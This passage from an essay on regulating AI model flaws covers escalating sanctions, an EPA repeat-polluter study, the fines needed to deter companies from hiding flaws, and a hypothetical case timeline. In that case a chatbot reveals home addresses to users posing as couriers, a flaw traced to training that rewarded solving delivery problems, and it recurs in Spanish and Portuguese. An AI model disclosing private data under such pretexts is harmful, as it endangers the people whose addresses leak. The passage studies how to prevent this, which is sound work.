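- the developer's evidence turns out to be false or incomplete
- a new tool or use exposes the flaw again.

A flaw with a different cause should start a new case, or the record of recurrences will become meaningless. The developer shouldn't be able to end a case by redefining the flaw. A change like the one Anthropic made for Fable 5.1 should need the regulator's agreement if that behaviour has an open or closed case.

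### Raising the pressure in steps

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator should have many increasingly severe sanctions. They draw these as a pyramid because most cases should be resolved at the wide base. In their example, the regulator starts with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the permanent loss of a licence. The regulator moves up the pyramid when a company resists and back down when it cooperates.

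A regulator whose only sanction is drastic is weaker than it looks. If it can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, the station can safely ignore it on all but extraordinary offences. The regulator can also use the sanction too readily. In June 2026, the US government went from a phone call to export controls on Fable 5 within hours.

Raising the penalty in steps while a company delays also makes stalling much less rewarding. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that a company that negotiates for months at least postpones the cost of a repair and may win concessions.

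A friendly start also helps inspectors learn more. Braithwaite saw coal-mine safety directors and nursing managers take an inspector aside, describe a hazard and explain that head office would pay for repairs only if the inspector insisted. Inspectors who acted like police officers learned much less. Safety staff at an AI company could be just as valuable to a regulator, but only if they believe it will treat an early warning differently from a cover-up.

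The direct evidence for the enforcement pyramid is weaker than its popularity suggests. A survey of 96 Australian agencies found some with enormous powers that they almost never used, but the data couldn't show whether those agencies got better results. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) suggests that practitioners like the idea partly because it justifies the freedom they want in their work. That is a good reason to publish in advance what will trigger each step.

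Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really responsive regulation*, say regulators should consider more than a company's attitude, including how it operates, how well the regulatory system works, and how both change. A small developer may miss a deadline because it has too few engineers to do the work, and a fine won't help it hire more.

The most serious objection to relying on persuasion in AI regulation is that it is far too slow if a model can help somebody build a weapon. The regulator should therefore restrict access according to the danger, starting on the first day if necessary, and set penalties according to the company's behaviour. A cooperative developer might then have to switch off a dangerous feature immediately but pay no fine.

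### What happened when repeat polluters paid more

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses this kind of escalation against air pollution. In 2011 a Texas oil refinery leaked benzene and other chemicals after somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open. The refinery became a "high priority violator", a status that brings more inspections and higher fines. It was fined double the usual amount for another minor release in 2012. It lost that status in 2013, after investing twice in equipment to control and monitor its emissions.

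Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated in *Escalation of Scrutiny* how much this system achieves, using more than 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. They estimated from the plants' decisions how burdensome each plant found fines, special scrutiny and new equipment. They then simulated what plants would do under different fines.

| Fines | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
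|---|---|---|
| Actual system | $320 | $1.53 million |
| No escalation, same average fine | $320 | $4.0 million (up 164%) |
| No escalation, same pollution damage | $1,980 (up 519%) | $1.53 million |
| Double fines for high priority violators | About $360 (up 13%) | $1.48 million (down 3.3%) |

Escalation works in the model because it reserves the heavy fines for plants that still haven't made repairs. Most plants never pay these fines but still have a reason to avoid them. Doubling the highest fines adds little, which suggests that a clear difference between the fines for first and repeated violations matters more than a very large top fine. In the actual system, average fines for high priority violators were already about 13 times those for ordinary violators.

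These results come from simulations that assume plants correctly predict how the regulator will behave, and Blundell and colleagues had only rough pollution data for most plants. Blundell found some independent support in a study of real enforcement in Florida, where the results held when he compared the Florida plants with plants in nearby southern states.

The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI. The EPA deals with thousands of plants that have learned over many years what to expect, while AI regulators deal with a few large companies and have hardly any record. Escalation based on past violations also can't prevent a catastrophic first violation. It is better suited to flaws that recur but cause limited harm each time.

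Under an EPA rule, a high priority violator keeps that status until it has resolved every outstanding violation, including minor ones. Regulators could easily copy this rule by keeping an AI developer under special scrutiny until it has fixed every open flaw.

### Fines, restrictions and the temptation to hide flaws

A daily fine suits a late repair because the total grows with each day of delay, as it did under Schering-Plough's consent decree. The fine has to exceed what the company earns by waiting. It should also apply to a failed repair, or a company could avoid it by submitting a useless one on time.

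Fines can make companies hide flaws, however. Suppose a repair costs *D*, an honest report brings no fine, and a company that hides the flaw has a chance *q* of being caught, after which it must pay for the repair and a fine *F*. Reporting is cheaper only if

*D* < *q* × (*D* + *F*), or *F* > *D* × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

If a repair costs $2 million and a company caught hiding the flaw must pay for the repair as well as a fine, the fine must exceed $8 million to deter hiding when the chance of being caught is 20%, but only $2 million when the chance is 50%. Rewards for outside researchers and protection for whistleblowers can therefore greatly reduce the fine needed by making detection more likely. The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which could raise or lower the fine needed.

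Restricting access protects people directly, and the regulator doesn't have to restrict everything. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining narrower limits so that a developer can take precautions without cutting everyone off. They also want developers to prepare fallback options in advance. The checker should test these options too.

Full withdrawal is sometimes the only safe choice, but it can hurt people who did nothing wrong. For example, a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages can't replace it immediately. Any exemption the regulator grants such a customer should name the permitted use, require extra monitoring and have an end date. The developer should still have a deadline for fixing the model, which Sun Pharma's Halol plant did not have for its repairs.

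### One flaw from report to closure

The hypothetical chatbot reveals people's home addresses to users who claim to be couriers. In this example, the regulator can set dates and impose fines, and it rates the flaw as serious but not catastrophic. All dates and amounts are illustrative.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher reports the flaw. The clock starts, and the developer saves a copy of the model and its logs |
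| 1 | The regulator sets a provisional severity |
| 3 | The developer has a filter in place and starts searching its logs for people whose addresses it revealed |
| 7 | An outside checker confirms that the filter stops the reported prompt and a first set of variants |
| 30 | The developer explains the cause: its training rewarded the model for solving delivery problems, whatever the user asked for |
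| 75 | The developer submits a retrained model |
| 90 | The filter's approval expires. The new model passes the acceptance test, so the regulator accepts it provisionally, with the filter as extra protection |
| 180 | Monitoring and a surprise retest find no failures. The regulator closes the case and publishes the results |

If the developer had missed the day 3 deadline, the regulator would have switched off address searches that same day. If it had missed the day 75 deadline, it would have received a public warning and then a daily fine. The filter would have stayed on throughout.

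On day 240 the developer releases an update. The checker repeats the tests with new prompts, and the model reveals two addresses to supposed couriers who write in Spanish. The test allows no failures, so the case reopens.

The developer restores the previous version within a day, because that version had passed. Two weeks later it reports that the update had reused some of the old delivery examples. The root cause is the same, so this is a recurrence. The regulator therefore sets the repair date itself instead of asking for a proposal. It chooses day 285, appoints a different checker and announces a fine of $50,000 for each day the repair is late.

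The developer submits a new version on time, but it fails testing in Portuguese. The fine starts the next day. A corrected version passes on day 305, so the developer owes a total of $1 million for the 20 days of fines. The regulator extends the monitoring period from 90 days to 180, so the case can't close before day 485.

If the developer had instead found the Spanish failure itself and reported it at once, the case would still reopen and the checks would be just as strict, but the developer could again propose its own repair date. If it had known about the failure and released the update anyway, the regulator could fine it immediately for hiding the flaw. Even then, withdrawing the whole chatbot would be excessive, because switching off address searches would protect people just as well.
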